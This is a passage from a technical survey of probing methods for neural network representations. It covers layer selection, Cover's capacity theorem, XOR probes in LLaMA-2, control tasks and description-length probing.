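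*Concept Probing* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) proposes a method that automatically chooses which layer to probe, based on how informative the layer's activations are about the concept and how regular they are with respect to it. The paper tests the method on several networks and datasets.

Other methods choose a layer based on changes between layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) argues that high accuracy may only mean that a layer carries forward what an earlier one computed. It therefore picks the layer where the probe's average score for positive examples rises most steeply, provided accuracy there is close to its peak. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) picks the layer where the concept's direction stops changing. It also warns that the layer with the best accuracy may simply be the one where the positive and negative sentences differ most in wording.

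*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) starts from several hypotheses about why middle layers can outperform the last one. One is that middle layers compress redundant information but keep what the task needs.

A better rule for selecting a layer can't correct for an unsuitable dataset, because a rule that uses the concept's labels depends on the examples the researcher provides. In the sarcasm example, a rule that takes the first layer whose accuracy is within 1 point of the best picks the second layer when the examples are rated 0 and 3, but the third when they are rated 1 and 2. A researcher who wants to say where sarcasm becomes readable should therefore check whether different examples give the same layer.

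### Measures that train no classifier

Some researchers measure how the activations are arranged instead of using a probe. Doimo's count of nearest neighbours with the same label can be used in any layer as well as on the raw input. He also grouped the activations into clusters around dense regions, without using labels. He then scored how well the clusters matched the labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one.

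He compared these measures with linear probes on 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 categories. In ResNet-152, a much deeper version of ResNet-18, the linear probe's accuracy rose almost in a straight line across the layers, while the other measures changed abruptly near the end.

| Layer of ResNet-152 | Neighbours in the same category | Match between clusters and categories |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
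| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The categories emerge gradually over 150 layers when measured with the probe, but appear in the last ten when measured by clustering. The results differ because the probe uses a flat boundary, which can divide activations that form one continuous cloud, whereas clusters need a thinly populated region between them. Clustering is therefore a stricter test of how distinct the categories are, and it can miss a concept that a probe detects easily.

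Doimo also found a middle peak without using a linear probe. In iGPT, an image model trained without category labels, the share of an image's neighbours that were in its category rose to 0.35 around layer 20 and fell to zero by the end of the network. A middle peak is therefore not always an artefact of fitting a linear classifier.

These measures depend on the probing dataset too. Moving and shrinking the MNIST digits changed the neighbour count before any network processed them. Class balance also affects the measures. If 90% of the examples are negative, even randomly chosen neighbours have the same label 82% of the time.

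DirectProbe (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) comes closer to measuring linear separability. It starts with every example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges nearby clusters with the same label, unless the region spanned by the merged cluster would overlap with a cluster of another label. If two labels end up with one cluster each, a flat boundary separates them, and the distance between the clusters gives the margin. If a label ends up in several clusters, a linear probe may not be enough. The result depends on the number of examples, because when a layer has more activations than there are examples, the regions almost never overlap, whatever the labels are.

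## When can a probe separate arbitrary labels?

Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with many weights and few training examples can fit even random labels. In the 1960s, Thomas Cover calculated how many examples make arbitrary labels hard to fit.

### Counting the labellings

Each example is a point in a space with one dimension per activation. N examples can have yes/no labels in 2^N ways. A labelling is separable if some flat boundary has all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the separable labellings for boundaries through the origin, the only kind available to a linear probe without a constant. For N points in d dimensions, the number is

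C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)],

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. The formula assumes general position, meaning that any d or fewer of the points are linearly independent. Other arrangements never have more separable labellings than this. Cover credited several earlier authors with versions of the theorem, but it now usually goes by his name and the date of his 1965 article.

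With four points in a plane, N = 4 and d = 2, so by the formula a line through the origin can separate 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. Rotating the line in a drawing confirms this. The line passes over each point once in half a turn, which gives four ways to divide the points. Either side of the line can be the positive one, so there are eight labellings.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that works by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(N, d−1) of the old labellings. Therefore

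C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

Adding a fourth point in the plane gives 6 + 2 = 8 separable labellings. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from the two labellings of a single point, gives the full formula.

When N is no larger than d, every labelling is separable. When N = 2d, exactly half are, because the sum then contains the first half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. As d grows, the fraction of separable labellings falls more and more abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

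| Dimensions d | Separable at N = 1.8d | Separable at N = 2d | Separable at N = 2.2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 50% | about 0.001% |

Cover therefore proposed 2d as the natural capacity of a linear classifier, or two examples per weight.

Most probes also have an intercept, a constant that lets the boundary move away from the origin. It acts like one extra activation that always equals 1, so d becomes d + 1 in the formula. The four points in the plane then have 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give opposite corners the same label. In the toy network, these are "a equals b" and its opposite, which no linear probe could read from the first layer. The intercept adds only two examples to the capacity, which makes little difference in a layer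 with thousands of activations.

### Thousands of activations, thousands of examples

A layer of LLaMA-2 13B has 5,120 activations at each token. A linear probe with an intercept can fit every labelling of up to 5,121 examples in general position, and half of the labellings of 10,242. Many probing datasets for language models have only a few thousand examples, so the probe could fit almost any labels on them. BERT has 768 activations per layer, and Pimentel and colleagues trained their English part-of-speech probe on 203,762 words, about 265 for each activation. By Cover's count, that probe has no realistic chance of fitting labels assigned at random to each occurrence of a word.

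In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how often real probing data are separable. They trained linear classifiers on six datasets, including Cities, CounterFact and CommonClaim, at all 28 layers of a language model, with very weak penalties on large weights. A classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset (90.5%). By dataset, the number of layers where this happened ranged from 22 for CounterFact to all 28 for a collection of sarcastic and serious headlines.

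Gao and colleagues treat the result only as a diagnostic signal because the training software sometimes warned that it hadn't converged. The warnings mainly cast doubt on the 16 failures, since a classifier that stops early may miss a boundary that exists. A classifier with zero training error has found a separating boundary even if the software warned that it hadn't converged. The test used the real labels, so it doesn't show how many of these layers could also separate random ones.

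Training error can't distinguish a well-represented concept from a poorly represented one here. On the headlines, where every layer was separable, Gao and colleagues' own probe had a held-out accuracy of 90% to 97% at the best layer of each of six language models. On CommonClaim, where 24 of 28 layers were separable, its best-layer accuracy was only 72% to 75%. Always guessing the more common label would do about as well on CommonClaim if the labels were as unbalanced as they seem to have been for most of the models that Jin and colleagues tested.

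### What held-out examples reveal

If random binary labels are independent and equally common, the training labels contain no information about the test labels. A probe that fits the training labels perfectly will still be right only about half the time on new examples, so testing on held-out data exposes most overfitting of this kind.

Cover also worked out how far the training examples determine the answer for a new one. He called a new point ambiguous if one boundary that fits the training labels would make it positive and another would make it negative. By the argument in Orhan's proof, this happens when a separating boundary can pass through the point. For a probe with an intercept and random separable labels, the probability is

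C(N, d) / C(N, d+1).

A new point is ambiguous if two boundaries can both separate the N training examples perfectly but give it different labels. When the number of dimensions d is large, the probability of this is close to 1 until N reaches 2d, then falls as 1/(N/d − 1). With three training examples per dimension, half of new points are still ambiguous, and with ten, about 11% are. A probe on LLaMA-2 13B with 2,400 training examples is far below the 2d threshold, so essentially any new input is ambiguous.

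Probes in this regime can still work well, for two reasons that Cover deliberately left out of his analysis. Examples of the same real class cluster together, and training tends to place the boundary between the clusters. A penalty on large weights strengthens this tendency toward a wide margin. Gao and colleagues compared a probe with a preset penalty to one whose penalty they tuned on a separate validation set. Tuning raised held-out accuracy by 3.5 points, averaged across layers, models and datasets. For hate speech in the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the average across layers rose from 66.3% to 74.0%. A low score from a badly tuned probe can therefore reflect the choice of boundary more than the layer.

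Gao and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model of penalised probes, in which accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to activations, the penalty and the strength of the signal. To check it on real activations, they trained probes on different fractions of their data in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. The predicted accuracies followed the measured ones closely, with a median correlation of 0.90 at the best penalty for each combination. They conclude that the ratio matters more than the number of examples alone. But the number of activations was fixed within each combination, so the two rose together and the experiment can't separate their effects.

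Held-out scores also mislead when the test set is small. With 100 balanced test examples, a probe that has only memorised random labels scores 60% or more about 3% of the time. If a researcher probes 40 layers and the probes' errors are independent, the chance that at least one probe scores that high is 68%.

### Do language models represent every exclusive-or?

The exclusive-or of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. In the toy network, it is the label that a linear probe can't read from a and b alone. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the surprising claim that whenever a linear probe can read two features from a language model, it can also read their exclusive-or.

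The main experiment used statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. The two features were whether the statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". Linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2 13B predicted the exclusive-or of the two almost perfectly on held-out statements, although a model has no obvious reason to compute it. They did equally well on other pairs of features, such as whether a text ended in "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

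The training set had 2,400 statements, so a probe could have fitted any labels on it. That doesn't explain the held-out scores, but Cover's formula helps in another way. The two features divide the statements into four groups, each with its own average activations. Suppose that adding "not" shifts the average by the same amount for Alice and Bob. For any linear probe, the scores of the four averages then satisfy

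score(Alice, "not") + score(Bob, no "not") = score(Alice, no "not") + score(Bob, "not").

The exclusive-or requires both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. But if the shift differs even slightly between Alice and Bob, the four averages no longer lie in one plane. A linear probe with an intercept can separate all C(4, 4) = 16 labellings of four points in general position in three dimensions. It can then separate the groups by their exclusive-or, as long as the difference between the shifts is large compared with the variation within each group.

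One commenter suggested that such differences could arise when the same parts of a network help compute both features, because each feature would then come out slightly differently when the other is present. Another thought the exclusive-or of "not" with other features might be useful to the model, because negation reverses the meaning of a sentence. That wouldn't explain the result for "true" and "banana", so interference between features seems the better general explanation, though nobody in the discussion tested it directly.

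To check whether the result came merely from having so many dimensions, the post's author shuffled the weights within each of the model's weight matrices. Probes on this "reset" network could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was no better than 75%. A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether at least one feature is present, since this matches the exclusive-or in three of the four groups. The reset network had the same number of activations and was tested on the same examples, so Cover's capacity was the same for both networks. The difference must therefore come from something in the trained weights, although a single shuffled network is a limited comparison.

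Attempts to repeat the finding suggest that probes cannot always separate arbitrary labels. A commenter who used another model and 100,000 product reviews got over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. The commenter described this result as preliminary. Others tested Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found an exclusive-or score above 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

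If exclusive-ors are often readable, a feature that never varies in the probing dataset can still affect a probe. For example, if every training statement is about geography, a statement's truth always equals the exclusive-or of truth with "is not about geography", so the probe learns a mixture of both directions. On other topics, the exclusive-or is the opposite of truth, so its part of the mixture lowers the probe's accuracy. If each direction has a separation of 2, accuracy is 92% on geography and 50% on other topics. If the exclusive-or's separation is only a third as large, the accuracies are 85% and 80%.

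The forum results are closer to the second case. The exclusive-or accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than the two basic features did. A truth probe trained only on Alice's statements also worked well on Bob's, though probes trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it.

### Scores below chance

On the reset network, some probes for whether a statement was true scored well below 50%. Readers of the post were suspicious because a probe that has learned nothing should be right half the time. With 600 test statements, the standard error at 50% is 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these scores.

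This happened because the test set depended on the training set. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, so the word "India" has no connection with truth. Eight go into the training set at random, and the other two go into the test set. A probe that can't detect truth may learn to give every statement about India whichever label was more common in training. In four splits out of nine, the two test statements have the same label. The training set then has more statements with the opposite label, so the probe gets both test statements wrong. In the other five splits, the training labels are tied and the probe gets half right on average by guessing. Its expected accuracy is therefore 28%.

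A large ratio of activations to examples makes this worse, because the probe can fit an accidental pattern for every country and city at once. Gao and colleagues' data may show the same effect. They repeated their CounterFact experiments with all statements about a subject kept on the same side of the split. The tuned probe's accuracy, averaged over layers and models, rose from 75.4% to 79.4%, much as accuracy rose when Yen kept paired passages together. This rise would be expected if most subjects appear in both true and false statements. A rival method that uses averaging, and so is less able to fit individual subjects, gained only about 1 percentage point.

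### When the inputs span fewer dimensions

Cover's d is the number of dimensions the examples span, which can be much smaller than the number of activations in the layer. If a probing dataset's activations all lie in an r-dimensional subspace, a probe without an intercept can fit at most C(N, r) labellings, no matter how many activations the layer has. In this sense, r is the effective dimension of the data in that layer.

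Compressible inputs can lower a probe's capacity. In the templates that Lee and colleagues used, a sentence had either 12 or 3 independent choices, each with 50 options. If each chosen option added a fixed contribution to the activations, regardless of the other choices, the 12 choices would span at most 12 × 49 + 1 = 589 dimensions, including the intercept, and the 3 choices at most 148. In a layer with 5,120 activations, the probe's capacity would then fall from about 10,000 examples to at most 1,178 or 296. Real activations aren't simple sums like this, as the exclusive-or results show, but Lee and colleagues' measurements also suggest that compressible inputs lower capacity.

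Exact repetition has a similar effect. A probe can fit all 2^5,000 labellings of 5,000 different inputs in general position in the same layer, but if the labels are random, it will do no better than chance on new inputs. If the data instead consists of 100 inputs that each appear 50 times with identical activations, no probe can give different labels to two copies of an input, so at most 2^100 labellings are separable. But if all copies of an input share one random label, a probe that fits the training copies will also be right on held-out copies because their activations are the same. This makes the overfitting harder to detect.

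This may also explain some of the failures in Gao and colleagues' separability test. They read the activations at the last token. If every statement ends with a full stop, those activations may be nearly identical for all statements in the earliest layers.

The effective dimension is rarely clear-cut. Small variations usually spread into every direction, so the activations span the full space in the strict sense that Cover's theorem uses. A probe can exploit these tiny variations if its weights are unrestricted, but a strong penalty on the weights mostly prevents this. The number of labellings a probe can fit in practice therefore depends on its penalty as well as on the layer and the data.

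### How many examples a comparison needs

Many probing studies compare two scores, such as those of two networks or two layers. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how many examples it takes to detect such differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one of the two probes gets right. They used the standard target of 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference in at least 80% of repetitions.

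If δ is the difference in accuracy and q is the share of items that exactly one probe gets right, a standard approximation for the necessary number of test items is

7.85 × q / δ².

With q = 20%, a difference of 10 points requires about 160 test items, 3 points about 1,700, and 1 point about 16,000.

Measurements by Zhu and colleagues fit this pattern. The team compared BERT with a version damaged by brief training on scrambled text. Accuracy at detecting whether two words in a sentence had swapped places differed by about 13 points, and 256 test sentences were enough to tell the models apart. Telling BERT from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, was harder on verb tense because the accuracies mostly differed by only 3 to 5 points. For that comparison, 1,024 test sentences were too few and 4,096 were enough. The training sets were always four times as large as the test sets, so better-trained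 probes may explain part of the improvement with larger test sets.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for choosing the size of the training set from a small pilot study, but its recommendations are unstable. For BERT and GloVe, they ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples, depending on the pilot. The formula also miscounts the possible probes. A probe with 769 weights, each with 2^32 possible values, can take (2^32)^769 forms, but the formula uses 2^32 × 769. Correcting this would make the recommendations for BERT about 350 times as large, raising a recommendation of 22,000 examples to about 8 million. The measured results don't depend on this formula and are a better guide.

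A linear probe and a small neural network, both trained on BERT to detect swapped words, differed in accuracy by about 1 point on about 16,400 test sentences. Zhu and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between them. The test set is too small to establish that, since detecting a true difference of half a point would take about 63,000 sentences if the probes disagreed on 20% of them.

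## What do controls on the labels show?

A probe can get a high score by learning the labels itself, so many researchers train the same probe again on randomised labels and compare the two scores. Some shuffle the labels among the examples. Others use the control task from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which assigns the same random label to every occurrence of a word. Papers sometimes call both methods a "control task", but the two methods rule out different explanations for a high score.

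### Shuffling the labels among the examples

Shuffling the labels keeps the inputs, their repetitions and the class balance, but breaks the link between each example and its label. On held-out examples, the probe should then do no better than it would without the activations, which is about 50% accuracy for two equal classes, or roughly the accuracy of always guessing the most common class for unequal ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that shuffles only the training labels and tests the probe on the real ones, which gives the same expected score.

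Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes on the activations for pairs of country names to predict whether the two countries share a border. As a control, they shuffled the labels 10 times, and the average accuracy was between 49% and 52% for every model. Selectivity, the real accuracy minus the control accuracy, was therefore accuracy minus chance, plus a little noise. That noise was enough to reverse the ranking of BERT and Word2Vec, a set of fixed word vectors. BERT was more accurate (85.6% against 84.9%) but had lower selectivity (0.34 against 0.36) because its control accuracy was two points higher.

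Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe relies on lookup. A probe might learn that Russia has many neighbours and answer "yes" whenever Russia is in the pair, without any information about where the other country lies. Shuffling breaks the link between Russia and "yes" as well as any real geography, so both would count towards selectivity. In the earlier example with 1,000 distinct inputs and 5,000 training examples, a lookup table was right 99.7% of the time in a layer that represented no concept. Shuffling those labels lowers its accuracy to 50%, giving it an apparent selectivity of almost 50 points.

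Shuffling is better suited to testing whether a score could be luck. In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels many times and repeats the whole experiment each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 1,000 shuffles on only 37 photographs of emeralds, which an expert had sorted into three clarity grades (21, 9 and 7 stones). They held out one photograph at a time and trained on the other 36. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.768 (p = 0.003) on a network trained to classify photographs and 0.636 (p = 0.053) on one trained to fill in missing parts of images.

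The shuffled scores are a better reference here than an AUROC of 0.5 because they are subject to the same bias as the real scores. Holding out a photograph makes its grade slightly rarer in the training set, which can push the AUROC for meaningless labels below 0.5.

Hackett and colleagues also replaced the activations with random numbers. Three kinds of probe then had an AUROC below 0.5, but XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.689. Judging by the p-values for similar scores, about 3% of label shuffles would score as high. If the four kinds of probe are independent, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is about 11%. The full study reported 20 p-values. Eight were below 0.05, where one would be expected by luck, so luck is unlikely to explain all eight. But each p-value compares the score for one network with scores from shuffled labels, so it doesn't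 establish that one network is better than another.

A small p-value also doesn't mean the layer holds much information. With 10,000 balanced test examples, an accuracy of 51% has a p-value of about 0.02.

Fully shuffling the labels can remove the link between a label and its position, which a control sometimes needs to keep. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied networks that track something along a sequence, such as how deeply brackets are nested. Brackets can't be deeply nested after only one symbol, so position alone gives some information about the label. The paper's control gave each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence, which preserved how common each label is at each position. Probes trained on these labels came within about a quarter of a percentage point of the accuracy that position alone allows, which was 24% for brackets. Probes trained on the real labels were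 at least 93.8% accurate on every task.

### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how well a probe can memorise words. For part of speech, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the real data. If "walk" got the tag for prepositions, it kept that tag in every sentence.

| Property of the real data | Labels shuffled among examples | One random label per word |
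|---|---|---|
| Inputs and how often they repeat | kept | kept |
| Class balance | kept exactly | kept roughly |
| Copies of a word tend to share a label | lost | kept, with no exceptions |
| Similar words tend to share a label | lost | lost |
| The label can depend on context | lost | lost |

The third row matters most. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the lookup table would score 99.7% on both the control task and the original labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

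The control's class balance only roughly matches that of the real labels, because a few words are very common. If one word makes up 5% of the text and gets a tag that normally covers 1%, that tag now covers about 6%. The balance changes more when the researcher makes every label equally likely. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) did this for 191 multiple-choice questions about images, assigning each question a random answer from A to D. In the real data, A was correct for 71 questions and B for 70. A probe that always answered A would be right 37% of the time on the real labels and about 25% on the control, so its selectivity would be 12 points even though it ignores the activations. Because each question got its own random label, this control is closer to shuffling than to a test of memorisation.

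The method also works for tasks that don't label single words. In a task where the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

### Part of speech in ELMo

They tested their control on ELMo, a language model with two layers that combine each word with its context. They trained the probes on 39,832 newspaper sentences. The table shows results for the first of these layers. The probes marked "narrow" reduce the activations to 10 numbers before predicting a tag.

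| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, narrow | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, narrow | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags but differ by up to 29 points on random ones. The larger neural network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that its greater capacity may explain the difference. Adding a second hidden layer changed little. Dropout, a common way to limit a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, also changed little.

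A linear probe can label most of the test set by memorising only a few thousand common words, because those words make up most of English text. This may explain how the linear probe reaches 71.2%, even though Cover's count implies that a linear classifier on ELMo's 1,024 activations can fit arbitrary yes/no labels for only about 2,000 different points, far fewer than the number of distinct words in the data.

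These scores show that a probe could have used lookup on the real task, but not that it did.

Selectivity also depends on the size of the training set. Training on about 10% or 1% of the sentences raised selectivity for part of speech with little loss of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the control task. That is plausible, but a smaller training set also contains fewer of the test words, and a probe can't learn the control label of a word that isn't in its training set. If 95% of test tokens are words from the training set and guesses on the rest are right 13% of the time, control accuracy can reach 95.7%. If only 75% of test tokens are words from the training set, it can't exceed 78%. This lower limit on control accuracy can raise selectivity by many points without any change in the layer.

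Controls can also change how layers rank. With a linear probe, the first layer had higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess the tag. The data fit this explanation, but almost all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task, where accuracy fell from 71.2% in the first layer to 65.2% in the second. A layer that only made words harder to identify would also gain selectivity, without representing grammar any better.

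### Is memorisation the right comparison?

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere. The ideal probe for a control task only has to memorise a list of words and their labels. It repeats the label of any word that appeared in training and gives every other word the most common label. They also question penalising memorisation, since knowing a language includes knowing thousands of individual words. Choosing the probe with the highest selectivity favours one that memorises poorly.

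Hewitt and Liang intended the control task as a memorisation exercise, and they describe the same upper limit on control accuracy, so the task's artificiality isn't a flaw in itself. The objection is stronger against using selectivity to choose a probe, because a researcher who wants to know how much information a layer holds has no reason to prefer a probe that misses some of it. But researchers comparing layers still need to know whether word identity could explain the difference.

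Both sides cite the same errors as evidence. The neural network probe often labelled names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural network probe combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name into something the layer doesn't represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the neural network probe makes fewer errors overall, so the simpler probe is more likely to mislead. The overall difference of 0.1 points is too small to settle the argument, and nobody tested the explanation for the errors directly.

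*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* argues that selectivity is closer than it seems to the criterion Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which compares a layer with a version of it stripped of context. If both criteria use log loss, their errors as estimates of information take a very similar form. The experiments are less conclusive. Selectivity measured in accuracy and the alternative measured in log loss had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.16 in three languages. But the accuracy and log-loss versions of the same criterion agreed just as poorly (0.06 to 0.18), so much of the disagreement may come from how researchers score the probes.

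### Control accuracy also depends on the layer

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this by comparing the language model GPT-2 with an untrained copy. They used two ordinary probes and a third method, which trains a prefix of artificial tokens placed before the text so that the model itself outputs the tag.

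| Method | Real tags, pretrained | Control task, pretrained | Control task, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |

The control labels are equally random for both networks, yet every method does worse on the untrained one. To solve a control task, a probe has to identify the word from the layer's activations and then map it to the label learned in training. Some layers make the word easier to identify than others.

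The prefix barely beats the majority baseline of 6.6% on the untrained network, even though it has the lowest selectivity on the pretrained model, about 20 points, which would suggest it is the method most prone to memorisation. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy reflects more than the probe. This makes selectivity less reliable for ranking probes, but it is consistent with Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers, which relies on word identity being easier to read from one layer than another.

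The majority baseline was 12.6% for the real tags and 6.6% for the control, so this version of the control task did not preserve class balance.

Selectivity can be negative when word identity is very easy to read from a layer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found this throughout the training of two language models for two properties, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. Both properties depend more on context than on the word, so it was easier for a probe to memorise a random value for each word than to predict the real one. A negative score doesn't mean that the layer lacks the concept, and in this case selectivity still rose steadily during training.

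A control task is of little use if the training and test sets share no words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses such a split to probe for how many times a character occurs in a word, and argues that a control task doesn't apply because memorised words can't help on the test set. This is right for exact lookup, and the control probe would score at chance, so selectivity would again be accuracy minus chance. But a probe that learned the count for "banana" might still guess correctly for a similar word such as "bananas".

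### Keeping more of the real labels

A better control can preserve the shortcut that a researcher wants to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run would lead to a correct answer. Copying states from earlier in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

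One control gave all states at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept the success rate at that position but removed any link between the labels and the particular questions. To beat the second control, a probe has to distinguish successes from failures at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

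The same method would work for words and would preserve their ambiguity. In the earlier example, a tenth of the tokens had ambiguous tags, a lookup table scored 96%, and a probe that used context perfectly could reach 100%. If a researcher shuffles the tags among the occurrences of each word, neither the table nor the probe can beat 96%. The probe's 4-point lead on the real labels is therefore due to context. The original control task can't measure this contribution because it has no ambiguous words.

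### Sending the labels as a message

Accuracy reflects how well a probe does at the end of training but not how many examples it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both together as a description length. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she needs to send the labels to Bob. With the online code, she never has to send the probe.

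1. They agree on a type of probe, its starting weights and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends a first block of labels with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train a probe on this block. They follow the same procedure on the same data, so their probes are identical.
4. Alice encodes the next block with the probe's probabilities, so each label costs as many bits as the probe's log loss on it.
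5. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice encodes the next block with it. They continue until Bob has every label.

If the first block has t₁ labels, the total is

t₁ log₂ K + the log loss on every later block, each measured before training on that block.

Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step. The next table shows a smaller, invented example with 1,600 yes/no labels, in which one concept is easy to learn and the probe has to memorise the other.

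| Labels sent | Easy concept, bits per label | Memorised concept, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 401 to 800 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 801 to 1,600 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 450 bits | 820 bits |

In the last block, the probes have the same log loss, so an ordinary test at that point would show no difference. The memorised concept takes almost twice as many bits because its probe learned more slowly.

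Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. Weights that don't need to be precise take fewer bits to send, and training removes units that take more bits to send than they save on the labels. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe that began with 1,000 units in each hidden layer kept 55 and 35 for part of speech, but 272 and 260 for the control task. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the online code doesn't explicitly count the size of the probe. A probe that is too complex for the data lengthens that code indirectly, by predicting poorly in the early blocks.

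### Where accuracy misled

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with 950,028 training words and included layer 0, the word embeddings, which don't depend on context. These results are for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the online code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Code length, real tags | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
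| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the real labels take far fewer bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried 10 probes with one or two hidden layers and 50 to 1,000 units per layer. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, all except the two with 50 units per layer. The real labels had the shorter code for all 10 probes, with both kinds of code. They therefore describe accuracy as wrong in those eight settings.

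Layer 0 identifies the word, and the word fully determines its control label but not its real tag, because some words have several possible tags. Layer 0 therefore holds complete information about the control labels and incomplete information about the real tags, so a good enough probe should score higher on the control. The higher accuracy correctly reflects this difference in information, but it doesn't measure how regular the labels are, and it misleads a researcher who takes it as evidence of grammatical structure.

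The difference in code length also depends on the dataset. Random labels don't follow any pattern, so Alice has to send each distinct word's label at least once. With 40,000 distinct words and 4 bits per label, that takes at least 160,000 bits for any layer and any probe. A text with a larger vocabulary would widen the gap between the real and control code lengths even if the layer stayed the same.

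The code lengths for real tags hardly changed with the probe. In layer 0, they ranged from 163,000 to 173,000 bits with the online code. This stability helps when comparing layers. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but it had the shorter code every time. The code lengths for the random control labels varied more, from 275,000 to 438,000 bits in layer 0, so the size of the gap between real and random labels still depends on the probe.

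### Class balance, repetition and size

To compare tasks, Voita and Titov report compression, the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the probe's code. Class imbalance can inflate this ratio. For yes/no labels, the uniform code uses 1 bit per label. If 10% of the labels are "yes", a code based only on this percentage needs an average of 0.47 bits per label, which is the label entropy. This gives a compression of 2.1 without using the activations. If 1% are "yes", the compression is 12.

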